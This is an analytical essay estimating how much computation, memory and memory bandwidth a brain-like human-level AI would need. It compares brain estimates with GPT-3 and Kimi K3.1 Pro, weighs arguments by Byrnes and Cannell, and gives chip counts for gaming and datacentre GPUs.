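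Christiano's low estimate is about particular skills. In 2018 he said that playing chess much better than a human takes a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain". Chess turned out to make very poor use of a human brain, although it had seemed to demand all of a person's intelligence. He thought that science makes better use of it, but that nobody knows how much better. He found it conceivable that an AI designed for science, but only as smart as a crow, would outcompete people at it.

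Byrnes checked the chess claim by comparing sizes. A network like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, probably has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. Counting computation reverses the comparison. At one spike per second and one FLOP per spike, the bee's brain performs about 10^9 FLOP/s. A chess network of 50 million parameters applies each one to all 64 squares, which takes about 6 billion FLOP per position, and AlphaZero examined tens of thousands of positions per second. That comes to more than 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times the bee's figure. A program can examine far fewer positions and still play well, so Christiano may be right about chess in general. But AlphaZero doesn't show that he is, because it made up for a small network by running it very often.

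### If researchers miss a principle

Programs could also be less efficient than the brain. Byrnes thinks that if his estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000 or more, the most likely reason is that researchers will have missed an important principle that the brain uses. The principle wouldn't be strictly necessary for intelligence, but it would reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude. Researchers would make up for its absence with scale, and they still wouldn't have discovered it a few years after the first AI at von Neumann's level.

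Byrnes also considers a milder version, in which researchers build an algorithm but only a small part of it is useful. Language researchers once did this, using a method called attention alongside many other components until a 2017 paper showed that the others were unnecessary. Byrnes gives this possibility little weight because he expects somebody to remove the useless parts within three years.

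Forecasters seem to have expected something like the brute-force outcome. The median of 108 forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was that a human-parity AI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes thought this was at least 3,000 times too high. He suggested that the forecasters had a much easier test in mind than he did, one that an enormous language model might pass without any important new ideas.

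*Foom & Doom 1* argues that language models lack a fairly simple core of intelligence that the human cortex has, and that AI companies work around its absence with huge amounts of computation and engineering. It still predicts that a human-level AI of the right kind would run on about one gaming GPU.

If he is right about language models, they would show how much computation it takes to do human work by scale alone, without the brain's principle.

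### GPT-3 and the language areas of the brain

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, it multiplies every parameter it uses by a number that depends on the text so far, then adds the result to a running total. One multiplication and one addition make 2 FLOP per parameter. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, so it takes about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

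Jacob Cannell, who has made his own estimates of the hardware AI needs, argued that the brain uses so many synapses because a large network with few active connections needs less computation than a compact one. Byrnes replied in 2023 that if this were true, the brain should get more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does.

He assumed that the cortex performs 10^14 FLOP/s, that a tenth of it does the kind of language and conceptual work that GPT-3 does, and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds:

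10^14 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 × 10^12 FLOP per thought

For GPT-3, he counted one forward pass, which produces a token, and one backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. He estimated that the two together take 3 × 10^11 FLOP, so GPT-3 seemed to need a tenth as much computation as the brain.

Cannell corrected the GPT-3 figure. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each pass, the two passes take about 8 × 10^11 FLOP. He also noted that the brain might perform only 10^13 FLOP/s, which would reduce the estimate for a thought to 3 × 10^11 FLOP. With his numbers, GPT-3 needs between a quarter and almost three times the computation that the brain's language areas use. He reasonably concluded that the two were about equal within the uncertainty.

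The pace of speech gives a reason to compare one pass with 0.3 seconds of brain activity. English speakers say roughly 150 words, or 200 tokens, per minute, which is one token every 0.3 seconds.

The weaker assumption is that GPT-3 and the language areas do the same job. Cannell cited studies in which the internal activity of language models predicts activity recorded from people's brains, and he took them as evidence that the two perform mostly the same computations. Byrnes answered by imagining that the visual cortex was exactly a convolutional network, which reuses the same small pattern detectors all over an image, and that scientists had invented only ordinary networks, which don't. The scientists would find similar features in similar layers and might wrongly conclude that the visual cortex was an ordinary network. The main clue to their mistake would be that the brain learned from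 fewer examples than their networks did.

Another commenter objected that the comparison assumes GPT-3 already has human-level language ability, which was the hardest part of the question. This objection was strong in 2023, since GPT-3 couldn't do most of the work that people do with language, but it is weaker for the models of 2026.

### A 2026 model at the pace of speech

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good model to test because its weights are public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked it the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026. The leading closed models might be better tests, but their makers don't usually publish parameter counts.

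Like most large models now, Kimi uses only a small part of its network for each token. Many of its layers contain hundreds of small networks, called experts, and only a few of them run at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model's computation therefore depends on its active parameters, while its memory needs depend on all of them. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, the earlier version, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 16 of 896 experts and activates only 104 billion parameters for each token. Kimi describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with more training, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists the same total size, so the number of active parameters should also be the same.

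At the pace of speech, the calculation is:

104 billion parameters × 2 FLOP = 2.1 × 10^11 FLOP per token

2.1 × 10^11 FLOP × 3.3 tokens per second = 7 × 10^11 FLOP/s

This is about a fourteenth of 10^13 FLOP/s and less than a thousandth of 10^15. The model also uses about 40% less computation per token than GPT-3, despite being far more capable. It has 16 times as many parameters in total, which means much of the added scale has gone into memory and training.

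The rule of 2 FLOP per parameter leaves out the computation needed to look back over earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer. K3 limits this computation by searching the whole text in only 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 keep a running summary of fixed size.

A closed model with ten times as many active parameters would need 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s at the same pace, which is still below 10^13.

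### Hidden reasoning and teams of agents

Speech is a poor measure of how much a model has to compute, because current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Each token of this reasoning takes as much computation as a token of the answer, though the reader may never see it. Companies also run several copies of a model as agents that work on parts of the same task.

The table shows how these change the total for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The speed of 77 tokens per second comes from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page and is the speed customers get.

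| Way of working | Tokens per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking, with no hidden reasoning | 3.3 | 7 × 10^11 |
| Speaking, with 10 hidden tokens for each spoken one | 37 | 8 × 10^12 |
| Writing continuously at the speed customers receive | 77 | 1.6 × 10^13 |
| Speaking, with 100 hidden tokens for each spoken one | 337 | 7 × 10^13 |
| 100 agents, all writing continuously | 7,700 | 1.6 × 10^15 |

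Only the last row goes above 10^15 FLOP/s, and it is still almost 200 times lower than the Metaculus median. A hundred agents would also usually finish before a person did, so for a fair comparison we should divide all the computation a model uses for a task by the time a person would take to do it.

For an eight-hour job, a budget of 10^13 FLOP/s allows about 3 × 10^17 FLOP in total, enough for Kimi to process 1.4 million tokens. At 10^15 FLOP/s, it could process 140 million. Kimi wrote about that many, 150 million, when Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, ran it through a set of ten tests. Artificial Analysis considers this very verbose compared with a median of 87 million. One of the tests, Humanity's Last Exam, has more than 2,000 difficult questions, far more than anyone could answer in a working day. Reading the questions and files would add to the tokens Kimi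 wrote, perhaps multiplying the total several times in tests where the model works as an agent.

Office work gives a more direct estimate. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 took nearly an hour per task on average on AA-Briefcase, a private test in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and similar work from large collections of files. If K3 wrote at 77 tokens per second for the whole hour, it produced about 280,000 tokens and used 6 × 10^16 FLOP. Reading a million tokens of files would add 2 × 10^17 FLOP. If a person needed eight hours for the same task, the combined total would average about 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s over that time, or about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s if the person needed only two hours.

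These estimates depend on guesses about how much input the model processes and how long a person takes, but both guesses would have to be far off to raise the estimates above 10^15. On tasks the model can do, it seems to use about as much computation as the brain does according to the lower estimates.

### How much of human work this covers

The comparison is useful only if the model does work worth comparing. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether AI agents can complete realistic programming tasks, Kimi reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. In one of Kimi's own trials, K3.1 Pro built a simulator of a walking human with 402 muscle components. The figure at first collapsed within seconds, but over 167 rounds of work the model improved the controller until the figure walked for 11.2 seconds.

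Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that closed models can handle tasks that take people 8 to 12 hours, and that open models reach the same level about four months later. At the 12-hour length, however, a model succeeds only half the time. The AA-Briefcase results show similar limits, with K3 meeting 51% of the grading criteria and the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, meeting 56%.

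How close Kimi is to the best models depends on the test. By Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro reached the same score as Claude Fable 5.1 93 days later. But Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the gap between open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12 when it replaced its main index with a new version. K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the new version and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. The new version relies more on private questions, which suggests that public tests somewhat overstate the abilities of open models, and that matching the best closed models may take more computation than Kimi uses.

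None of this meets Byrnes's standard. His 2025 example of something language models couldn't do was writing a business plan, founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in annual revenue, all without human help. He predicted that they never would, even with better training and more software around them. Their mathematical achievements since then are evidence against a low limit on what they can discover, but proving a theorem is different from running a company for years.

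For a large part of skilled office work and programming, then, scale has made up for whatever principle language models lack, and running them has still taken only about 10^14 FLOP/s or less. This eases Byrnes's main doubt as far as arithmetic is concerned, and makes 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s look far too high for an AI that does ordinary professional work. It supports Yudkowsky much less, because a 1995 home computer, which performed perhaps 10^8 FLOP/s, would take about 35 minutes to produce one of Kimi's tokens, even with unlimited memory.

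Language models can do a lot of human work with this much computation, but a brain-like AI would use a different method. The main difference would likely be in how it learns.

### What continual learning could add

Kimi's parameters stay fixed while it works, so it can use new information only by keeping it in its context, the text it can look back over. The context holds a million tokens, which a person talking without a break would take about 83 hours to fill. Kimi, writing at 77 tokens per second, would fill it in under four hours. After that, it has to discard material or rely on notes and summaries. A person who has spent a month in a job has learned things without needing to write them down.

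Byrnes considers learning during use essential for human-level AI. A single round of learning takes modest computation. Adjusting the parameters by gradient descent after each token would take roughly another 2 to 4 FLOP per active parameter, so Kimi would need up to 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s at the pace of speech.

One round of training may not be enough to match evolution's tuning of the brain. Language models use about as much computation as the brain to produce a sentence, but they need far more examples to learn how, which may be because that tuning is hard to match. Cannell estimated that GPT-3 trained on almost 1,000 times as much language as a person's language areas receive. He estimated that this training used 3 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 10^21 to 10^22 for those areas over about 30 years.

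A copy that learned its job this inefficiently might have to go over each new token many times, or practise on many invented variations. At 1,000 rounds per token, learning from everything it heard or said at the pace of speech would take 1 to 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, far more than the thinking itself. If it learned from only one token in a hundred, it would need about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

Byrnes expects learning to be selective in this way. He thinks the cortex changes only where something unexpected happens, and he guesses that keeping track of new and unlikely ideas involves less than 1% of spikes through synapses. If the brain's learning rule is also as efficient as human experience suggests, a program that used it would need few rounds per token, and learning would add little to the 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s he allows. Researchers can't test this with current language models, because the number of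 rounds depends on a learning rule that nobody has found.

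## How much memory and memory bandwidth would one copy need?

An RTX 4090 performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, which is Byrnes's upper bound for a brain-like AI. It could still have too little memory or memory bandwidth, because a copy has to store its learned information and read it fast enough to calculate with it.

The weights must fit in the card's 24 GB of main memory. The memory next to the card's arithmetic units holds only tens of megabytes, so a 10 GB network can't stay there. The card has to read the weights from main memory again at every step of thought, even if they haven't changed.

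At 1,000 GB per second, an RTX 4090 takes 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory, so it can do this about 42 times a second. Spreading a larger network over more cards doesn't change that number, because each card adds memory and bandwidth in the same proportion, as long as the cards can work at the same time and exchange results quickly. If a program reads all its weights fewer than 42 times a second, it will run out of memory capacity before it runs out of bandwidth.

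### Byrnes's estimate of 10 GB

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that an adult brain stores about 10 GB of useful information or less. He estimates that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores the kinds of information that a language model also contains, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. GPT-3's parameters take up 700 GB as 32-bit numbers, and he guesses that engineers could compress them to 100 GB with little loss. He also guesses that GPT-3 contains 100 times as much of this information as any person's brain, which leaves about 1 GB for the person. If the rest of the cortex stores information at the same density, the total is about 10 GB.

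That is about 10^11 bits spread over 10^14 synapses, or 0.001 bits per synapse.

Later measurements support his guess about compression. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models could memorise at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) tested made-up facts instead and found a capacity of 2 bits per parameter. At these rates, GPT-3 could hold 44 to 79 GB.

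The factor of 100 is harder to check, but it doesn't look unreasonable. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that English Wikipedia and textbooks combined contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is under 2 GB. Nobody knows all of that, so 1 GB seems generous for the part one person knows.

The argument is weakest where it extends from language to the rest of the cortex, which also handles sight, sound and movement. Byrnes replies that AI models already do a decent job of recognising speech, interpreting images and controlling robots, and he believes each would compress to less than a gigabyte. But doing a decent job is a lower standard than performing as well as a human, especially for movement.

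### Estimates from how fast people learn

Another way to estimate the total is to multiply the rate at which people learn by the length of a life, as the psychologist Thomas Landauer did in 1986. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes how he reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple-choice, so even a vague memory counted, and he often compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material. People retained about two bits per second, whatever the material. Over a lifetime, that adds up to a few hundred megabytes.

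Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) gets a higher figure because it starts from champions at memorising cards and digits, who take in about 10 bits per second. Someone who kept that up for 100 years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 GB. The genome could add at most 0.8 GB, for a total of about 5 GB. Byrnes's 10 GB corresponds to 100 bits per second for 25 years, which he thinks is too high if anything.

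All these figures depend on what a test can detect. Landauer, for example, didn't measure how much people learn by practising on a bicycle. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that two critics of Zheng and Meister argue that the 10-bit limit holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system.

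Zheng and Meister answer a similar objection about unconscious learning by citing an experiment in which kittens raised among vertical stripes developed a visual cortex adapted to vertical lines. This changes a great many synapses, but the brain has learned only that most lines are close to vertical, which takes about two bits to write down. Extensive rewiring can therefore store very little information, though the experiment doesn't show that a violinist's years of practice can be summed up as briefly.

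The senses deliver about 10^9 bits per second. If the brain kept a millionth of that, it would store 100 GB in 25 years, so the low estimates can be right only if it discards nearly everything. *Graceful forgetting* (2025) reports that memory scholars disagree about whether it does.

### Kim Peek and the correction to 100 GB

In June 2024 Byrnes added a correction to his post, saying that he was now unsure of a 10 GB limit and more comfortable with 100 GB. A commenter, Gunnar Zarncke, had reminded him of memory savants such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised 9,000 to 12,000 books almost word for word. Zarncke allowed a megabyte per book, or 9 GB for 9,000 books. Byrnes thought 3 GB might be enough if Peek stored whole words instead of letters, but Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress.

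The reports about Peek are hard to reconcile with the experiments on memory champions. At 10 bits per second, learning 3 GB would take 76 years without sleep. Either Peek learned much faster than the champions or people have exaggerated how much he remembered.

If accurate, the reports are evidence of how much a brain can hold, but a human-equivalent copy may not need that much memory. Most good engineers haven't memorised a single book. Zarncke also recalled that, until later in life, Peek made few connections between the things he had read.

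### What the two figures mean for a gaming card

If a copy's weights take up 10 GB, they fit on one RTX 4090, which can read all of them 100 times a second. If they take up 100 GB, the card's bandwidth would allow only ten readings a second, and the weights wouldn't fit in its memory. Five cards could hold them, with 20 GB on each. If each card read only its own share, the five could read the full set of weights 50 times a second.

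Nobody knows how many times a second an AI would have to read its weights from memory to think at human speed. A language model generating text at the pace of speech reads the weights it uses about three times a second, once for each token. A program that updated its whole network every 10 milliseconds would need to read its weights 100 times a second.

Byrnes suspects that a copy would rarely need to read everything in its memory. He imagines someone who can't say what a painting resembles until a friend mentions a silly drawing from their schooldays, and then the likeness is obvious. If the brain compared each new sight with every stored memory, nobody would need such a hint. He concludes that most memories are dormant until another thought leads to them. The example isn't conclusive, because a brain that searched every memory but compared them badly could fail in the same way. But if he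 is right, a PC could keep dormant memories in RAM and load them onto the graphics card when needed. The link between the two carries about 30 GB per second, so fetching one gigabyte would take about a thirtieth of a second.

After the correction, he kept his 75% probability that a single gaming PC would be enough, saying he had already allowed for errors of this size. That is reasonable for bandwidth but less convincing for capacity, because he had assumed a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, and 100 GB would fit in one PC only if most of it could be stored off the card.

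Several things could make the memory requirement larger than the amount of information stored:

- *Weights are an inefficient way to store facts.* A one-byte parameter holds about 2 bits of knowledge, so 10 GB of information could take 40 GB of weights, and 100 GB could take 400 GB. Byrnes's calculation from GPT-3 avoids this problem because it starts from the size of compressed weights. The estimates based on learning speed and on Peek's books don't.
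- *A copy also needs working memory.* Byrnes expects this to be small, since the cortex has only 20 billion neurons. But one byte for each of them is 20 GB, which would nearly fill the card. His estimate works better if a program can replace groups of neurons with single units.

Bandwidth also limits how much of the card's arithmetic speed a program can use. An RTX 4090 can read 10^12 one-byte weights per second. If the program uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition, it performs 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about 2% of the card's speed without matrix units. To reach that speed, it has to use each weight about 40 times per read.

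Byrnes's explanation of why the brain needs so many synapses suggests that this might be possible. A synapse both stores information and calculates with it, so if one fact matters to 1,000 calculations, the brain may need 1,000 synapses to hold it. The visual cortex has perhaps hundreds of thousands of small patches, and each has to learn separately to detect edges, whereas a program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. One commenter objected that each parallel unit of a chip needs its own copy of the program, but those copies sit in small memories next to the arithmetic units and take no extra space in main memory. The bigger problem is that the visual cortex is only 18% of the neocortex, and Byrnes admits he has no comparably tidy explanation for most of the rest.

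### How much a synapse can hold

Measurements of synapses give much higher figures than 0.001 bits. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), Bartol, Bromer and colleagues reconstructed a tiny block of a rat's hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. In a few places, one axon had made two synapses on the same dendrite. The two synapses in each pair had received the same signals, so any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. Their spines were almost identical in size. Across the whole block, spine sizes varied by a factor of 60, enough for about 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits per synapse.

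Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, analysed the same tissue by another method and found 24 synapse sizes, or 4.1 to 4.6 bits. Both results depend on at most 20 pairs of synapses. The number of bits also varies by region. In *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation*, Samavat et al. (2022) found only 2 bits in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus. This had risen to 3 bits within 30 minutes of stimulation that strengthened the synapses.

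At 4.7 bits each, 10^14 synapses could hold about 59 TB, nearly 6,000 times Byrnes's original estimate. The pattern of connections could also store information. *Cellular computation and cognition* estimates that if each of 10^10 cortical neurons could make or break connections with just ten others, the choice of connections would store 10^11 bits, or about 12 GB.

These are upper limits on capacity, and a network may use only a small part of it. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* points out that counting a synapse's possible states shows how much an ideal observer could read from it, but the brain has to retrieve its memories through spikes. Language models show a similar gap. A 16-bit weight can take more than 65,000 values, but Morris and colleagues found that each weight stores only about 3.5 bits. Using 32-bit weights raised this to 3.8 bits.

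The time it takes to set a synapse this precisely also suggests that the brain doesn't write several new bits to each synapse whenever something happens. Synapses are unreliable, and Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse that releases transmitter on a tenth of its spikes would have to average over about 1,300 spikes to reach the observed precision, which takes about 22 minutes at one spike per second.

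Byrnes could therefore still be right despite these measurements. But if synapses can each hold several bits and store only 0.001 bits on average, more than 99.9% of their capacity must be redundant or spare, and he would need to explain why.

### Cannell's case for counting synapses

In a comment on Byrnes's post, Jacob Cannell accepted that the brain probably stores far less than 10^14 bytes of information. He argued that this is irrelevant to the size of an efficient brain-like program, because a circuit that saves computation can't also be compact.

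Cannell gave the example of storing a three-dimensional scene. A neural network can compress the scene into a small set of weights, but it has to use all of them to work out what is at a single point. A search tree or lookup table takes up much more memory but finds what is at that point in a few steps. He thinks the brain is like the lookup table, with a huge number of synapses but few in use at any moment.

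If an efficient program has to keep all those synapses, bandwidth becomes a serious problem. Suppose that 10^14 spikes pass through synapses each second and the program reads one byte for each:

10^14 spikes per second × 1 byte = 10^14 bytes per second

An RTX 4090 reads 10^12 bytes per second, so the program needs the bandwidth of 100 cards. At Byrnes's preferred rate of 0.1 spikes per second, ten cards would be enough.

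Capacity is a tighter limit. The program has to store a synapse whether or not a spike arrives:

10^14 bytes ÷ (2.4 × 10^10 bytes per card) ≈ 4,200 cards

A lower firing rate doesn't reduce this number. One byte per synapse may be too little, though a detailed emulation needs petabytes because it stores far more, at 16 bytes or more per synapse. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, notes that a record of a synapse must identify the two neurons it joins. Choosing one target among 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, or almost five bytes. Most connections are local, so a program could use shorter addresses, but these would still take up memory.

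Experience with brain simulations supports Cannell on this point. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and the connections between chips, rather than raw processing power, are now the main hardware limits on simulations at the scale of mammal brains. But those simulations copy the brain's circuit, and Byrnes expects a programmer who understands the brain's algorithm to write a program with a different structure.

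Cannell is right that programmers can often trade memory for computation, but his example doesn't show how much extra memory the brain uses for this. If the brain used 1,000 times more memory than necessary to save computation, we would expect it to need much less computation than a compact network like GPT-3. But as far as anyone can tell, the brain's language areas and GPT-3 use roughly equal amounts of computation.

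### A sparse circuit on dense hardware

Cannell also argued that 10^14 FLOP/s on a GPU can't match 10^14 spikes through synapses per second. A GPU reaches its highest speeds by multiplying full grids of numbers, but a grid representing the brain's connections would be mostly zeros.

Imagine a grid with a row for each sending neuron in a patch of cortex and a column for each receiving neuron. By Cannell's estimate, at most one pair in ten is connected, so a grid that covers all 10^14 synapses has 10^15 entries. The matrix units multiply every entry at every step, including the zeros and the connections from silent neurons. If the program takes 100 steps a second:

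10^15 entries × 100 steps per second = 10^17 operations per second

This is 1,000 times the number of spikes. A factor of 10 comes from missing connections, and a factor of 100 comes from neurons that are connected but silent.

For a single copy, the dense method would need even more hardware than Cannell's figure suggests, because of memory bandwidth. About 300 RTX 4090s could perform 10^17 FLOP/s using 8-bit arithmetic on their matrix units, but reading 10^15 one-byte entries 100 times a second would take the bandwidth of 100,000 cards.

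A programmer would therefore do better to store only the real connections and read them when a spike arrives, which brings the estimate back to 4,200 cards. The figure of 10^17 FLOP/s reflects how badly matrix units suit a circuit wired like a brain. A brain-like AI wouldn't necessarily need that much computation, because its designers could choose another circuit.

### Room to learn

Byrnes made a second correction in 2024. He had confused the amount of information a network stores with the amount it could store. For example, a language model with 100 billion parameters that has trained on a single token can store a lot of information but has learned almost none.

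He now thinks spare capacity is important for learning. On his account, a small part of the cortex's memory holds the picture of the world that a person believes and acts on. The rest keeps track of a vast number of unlikely ideas, in case enough evidence emerges to take one seriously. This would explain why engineers get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. The unlikely ideas are useful during training, and engineers can discard them afterward.

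A copy that learns on the job can't throw away the unlikely ideas. Byrnes says this made him take the bandwidth problem more seriously, although he still doubts it will matter. If, as he guesses, under 1% of spikes through synapses involve those ideas, a program could use a small, compressed store for most of its thinking and occasionally consult a much larger one.

Such a division would nearly solve Cannell's bandwidth problem. If 1% of 10^14 spikes per second needed the large store, the program would read 10^12 bytes per second from it, a rate one RTX 4090 can handle. The large store could still occupy 100 TB, but it wouldn't all have to be in fast memory. In theory, a hundred solid-state drives, each holding 1 TB and reading 10 GB per second, would provide enough space and speed. In practice, drives are much slower at reading small, scattered pieces of data, and constant rewriting wears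 them out.

Evidence from language models also suggests that fast learning takes extra space. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites the finding that models store 2 bits per parameter when each fact appears 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appears 100 times. People often learn a fact from one hearing. If capacity halved with each further tenfold drop in repetitions, a model trained on each fact once would store a quarter of a bit per parameter, and 10 GB of information would take 320 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that the pattern continues that far, but if it does, a copy could need hundreds of gigabytes of memory to learn and remember 10 GB of information.

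Cannell makes a related argument that the brain can add synapses easily but has little experience to learn from, so it uses a very large network to learn as much as possible from each example. GPT-3 had the opposite problem, with abundant text and limited memory.

Too little storage can also cause forgetting. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, explain that when synapses have a limited number of strengths, new memories overwrite old ones. They also found that a good learning rule can avoid much of this loss. With such a rule and a realistic number of synapses per neuron, these synapses store about as much as synapses with unlimited strengths.

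The learning method takes up memory too. Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, keeps two running averages for every weight. If these are stored at the same precision as the weights, a 10 GB network would need 30 GB, more than an RTX 4090 can hold.

### What large language models suggest

Language model designers can choose between compact networks and large, sparse ones, and they have moved toward large, sparse ones, the direction Cannell describes. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, needs far more memory than GPT-3 but less computation per token, because it activates under 4% of its parameters at a time.

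The main problem with running Kimi on gaming cards would be memory capacity. At four bits per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 TB, enough to fill 59 RTX 4090s. Each token requires reading only about 52 GB of those weights. At the pace of speech, that is about 170 GB per second, or about a sixth of one card's bandwidth.

| What the copy stores | Memory | RTX 4090s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
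| A lifetime of learning at 2 bits per second (Landauer) | A few hundred MB | 1 |
| A lifetime at 10 bits per second, plus the genome (Zheng and Meister) | 5 GB | 1 |
| Byrnes's estimate in 2023 | 10 GB | 1 |
| Byrnes's estimate in 2024 | 100 GB | 5 |
| 100 GB of information, at 2 bits per one-byte weight | 400 GB | 17 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, at four bits per parameter | 1.4 TB | 59 |
| One byte per synapse (Cannell) | 100 TB | About 4,200 |

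Kimi does much skilled work with about a seventieth of the memory that Cannell's calculation requires. It also stores some knowledge that no human worker has. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model trained on 100 passes through Wikidata, a public database, would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in it. A copy that knew only as much as one person could leave out most of those facts.

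This evidence favours Cannell's view of how efficient programs will be built and Byrnes's view of how large they must be. It is less informative about a copy that keeps learning, because Kimi's weights don't change while it runs.

### Sharing weights among copies

Companies that run language models reduce how often the chip must read weights from memory by *batching* requests. The chip reads a weight once and uses it for many customers' requests before moving on to the next. A 10 GB network serving one user on an RTX 4090 uses about 2% of the card's arithmetic capacity. Serving 40 users at once could use nearly all of that capacity, with each user getting the same speed as one user alone. Each user still needs separate memory for the text the model is working on.

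Batching also reconciles Cannell's two figures of 100 and 4,200 cards. Storing a single copy with 10^14 one-byte synapses takes 4,200 cards. Those cards can read every synapse 42 times a second, but one copy needs only one reading a second, so the same cards could run 42 identical copies, or one per 100 cards. The cards' arithmetic capacity would be enough for about 3,500 copies.

Sharing memory reads between copies could further reduce the memory bandwidth needed per copy, but it works less well for sparse networks. Copies that are thinking about different things use different synapses, so data read for one copy is often useless to the others. Kimi already has this problem. Each token uses 16 of the 896 experts in a layer, so the model has to process 56 tokens together for each expert to receive an average of one token.

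All of this depends on the copies having the same weights. Once each copy has learned from its own experience, the weights differ, and the hardware has to store and read a separate set for each. This hardly matters at 10 GB per copy, since every copy could have its own gaming card, but at 100 TB it would be extremely expensive, because each copy would need 4,200 cards to itself.

The copies could share one frozen set of weights and store only their differences. Engineers already adapt language models this way, by adding small sets of extra weights called adapters. The amount of new information may be small enough for this to work, since a copy that learned 100 bits per second through a 2,000-hour working year would acquire 90 MB.

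The learning algorithm determines whether those 90 MB could stay in a small set of weights. The brain seems to spread its changes widely. If a brain-sized copy changed its synapses as fast as dendritic spines appear and disappear in adult mice, 3 to 5% of them would differ after two weeks. Storing that copy's own changes would take 3 to 5 TB, enough to fill the memory of 125 to 210 RTX 4090s. Some of that turnover probably has nothing to do with learning, and a program could skip it.

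An operator could also merge what all the copies had learned into one set of weights every night. That would keep memory requirements low, but the copies would no longer have memories of their own.

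## How many chips and watts does one copy need at human speed?

To run a copy at human speed, hardware has to do enough arithmetic, hold everything the copy has stored and read it quickly enough. Each requirement gives its own number of chips:

- *Arithmetic:* FLOP/s needed ÷ (one chip's peak FLOP/s × utilisation)
- *Memory capacity:* bytes needed ÷ bytes one chip can hold
- *Memory bandwidth:* bytes per second needed ÷ bytes per second one chip can read

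The copy needs as many chips as the largest of these numbers. Adding them would count the same chips more than once, because a card bought for its memory also has arithmetic units. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* similarly notes that the price of a machine's communication speed also covers its FLOP/s.

Suppose a copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the amount Carlsmith considers more likely than not to be enough. An H100 does 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s at FP16 with its matrix units, so one running at full speed would almost be enough. Real programs run slower than that, and at 30% utilisation the copy needs 3.4 H100s, so in practice four. If its algorithms can't use the matrix units, each H100 does only 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s in FP32, and the copy needs 15 of them at full speed or 50 at 30% utilisation.

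The 30% is an assumption for a program that suits the chip fairly well. The brain simulation by Lu and colleagues used about 0.1% of its GPUs' ordinary arithmetic speed. At that efficiency, a copy would need about 15,000 H100s to get 10^15 useful FLOP/s.

### Chip counts

The table below assumes FP16 arithmetic on matrix units at 30% utilisation. The low memory case is Byrnes's original estimate of 10 GB, which the program reads 100 times a second. The high case is Cannell's 100 TB, which allows one byte per synapse, and the program reads one byte for each of 10^14 spikes per second. A number below 1 means several copies could share one chip.

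| FLOP/s needed | Memory needed | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 | Rubin | What sets the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10 GB | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.05 | Bandwidth |
| 10^14 | 10 GB | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.34 | 0.08 | Arithmetic |
| 10^15 | 10 GB | 20 | 16 | 3.4 | 0.83 | Arithmetic |
| 10^17 | 10 GB | 2,000 | 1,600 | 340 | 83 | Arithmetic |
| 10^18 | 10 GB | 20,000 | 16,000 | 3,400 | 830 | Arithmetic |
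| 10^13 to 10^17 | 100 TB | 4,200 | 3,100 | 1,250 | 350 | Capacity |
| 10^18 | 100 TB | 20,000 | 16,000 | 3,400 | 830 | Arithmetic |

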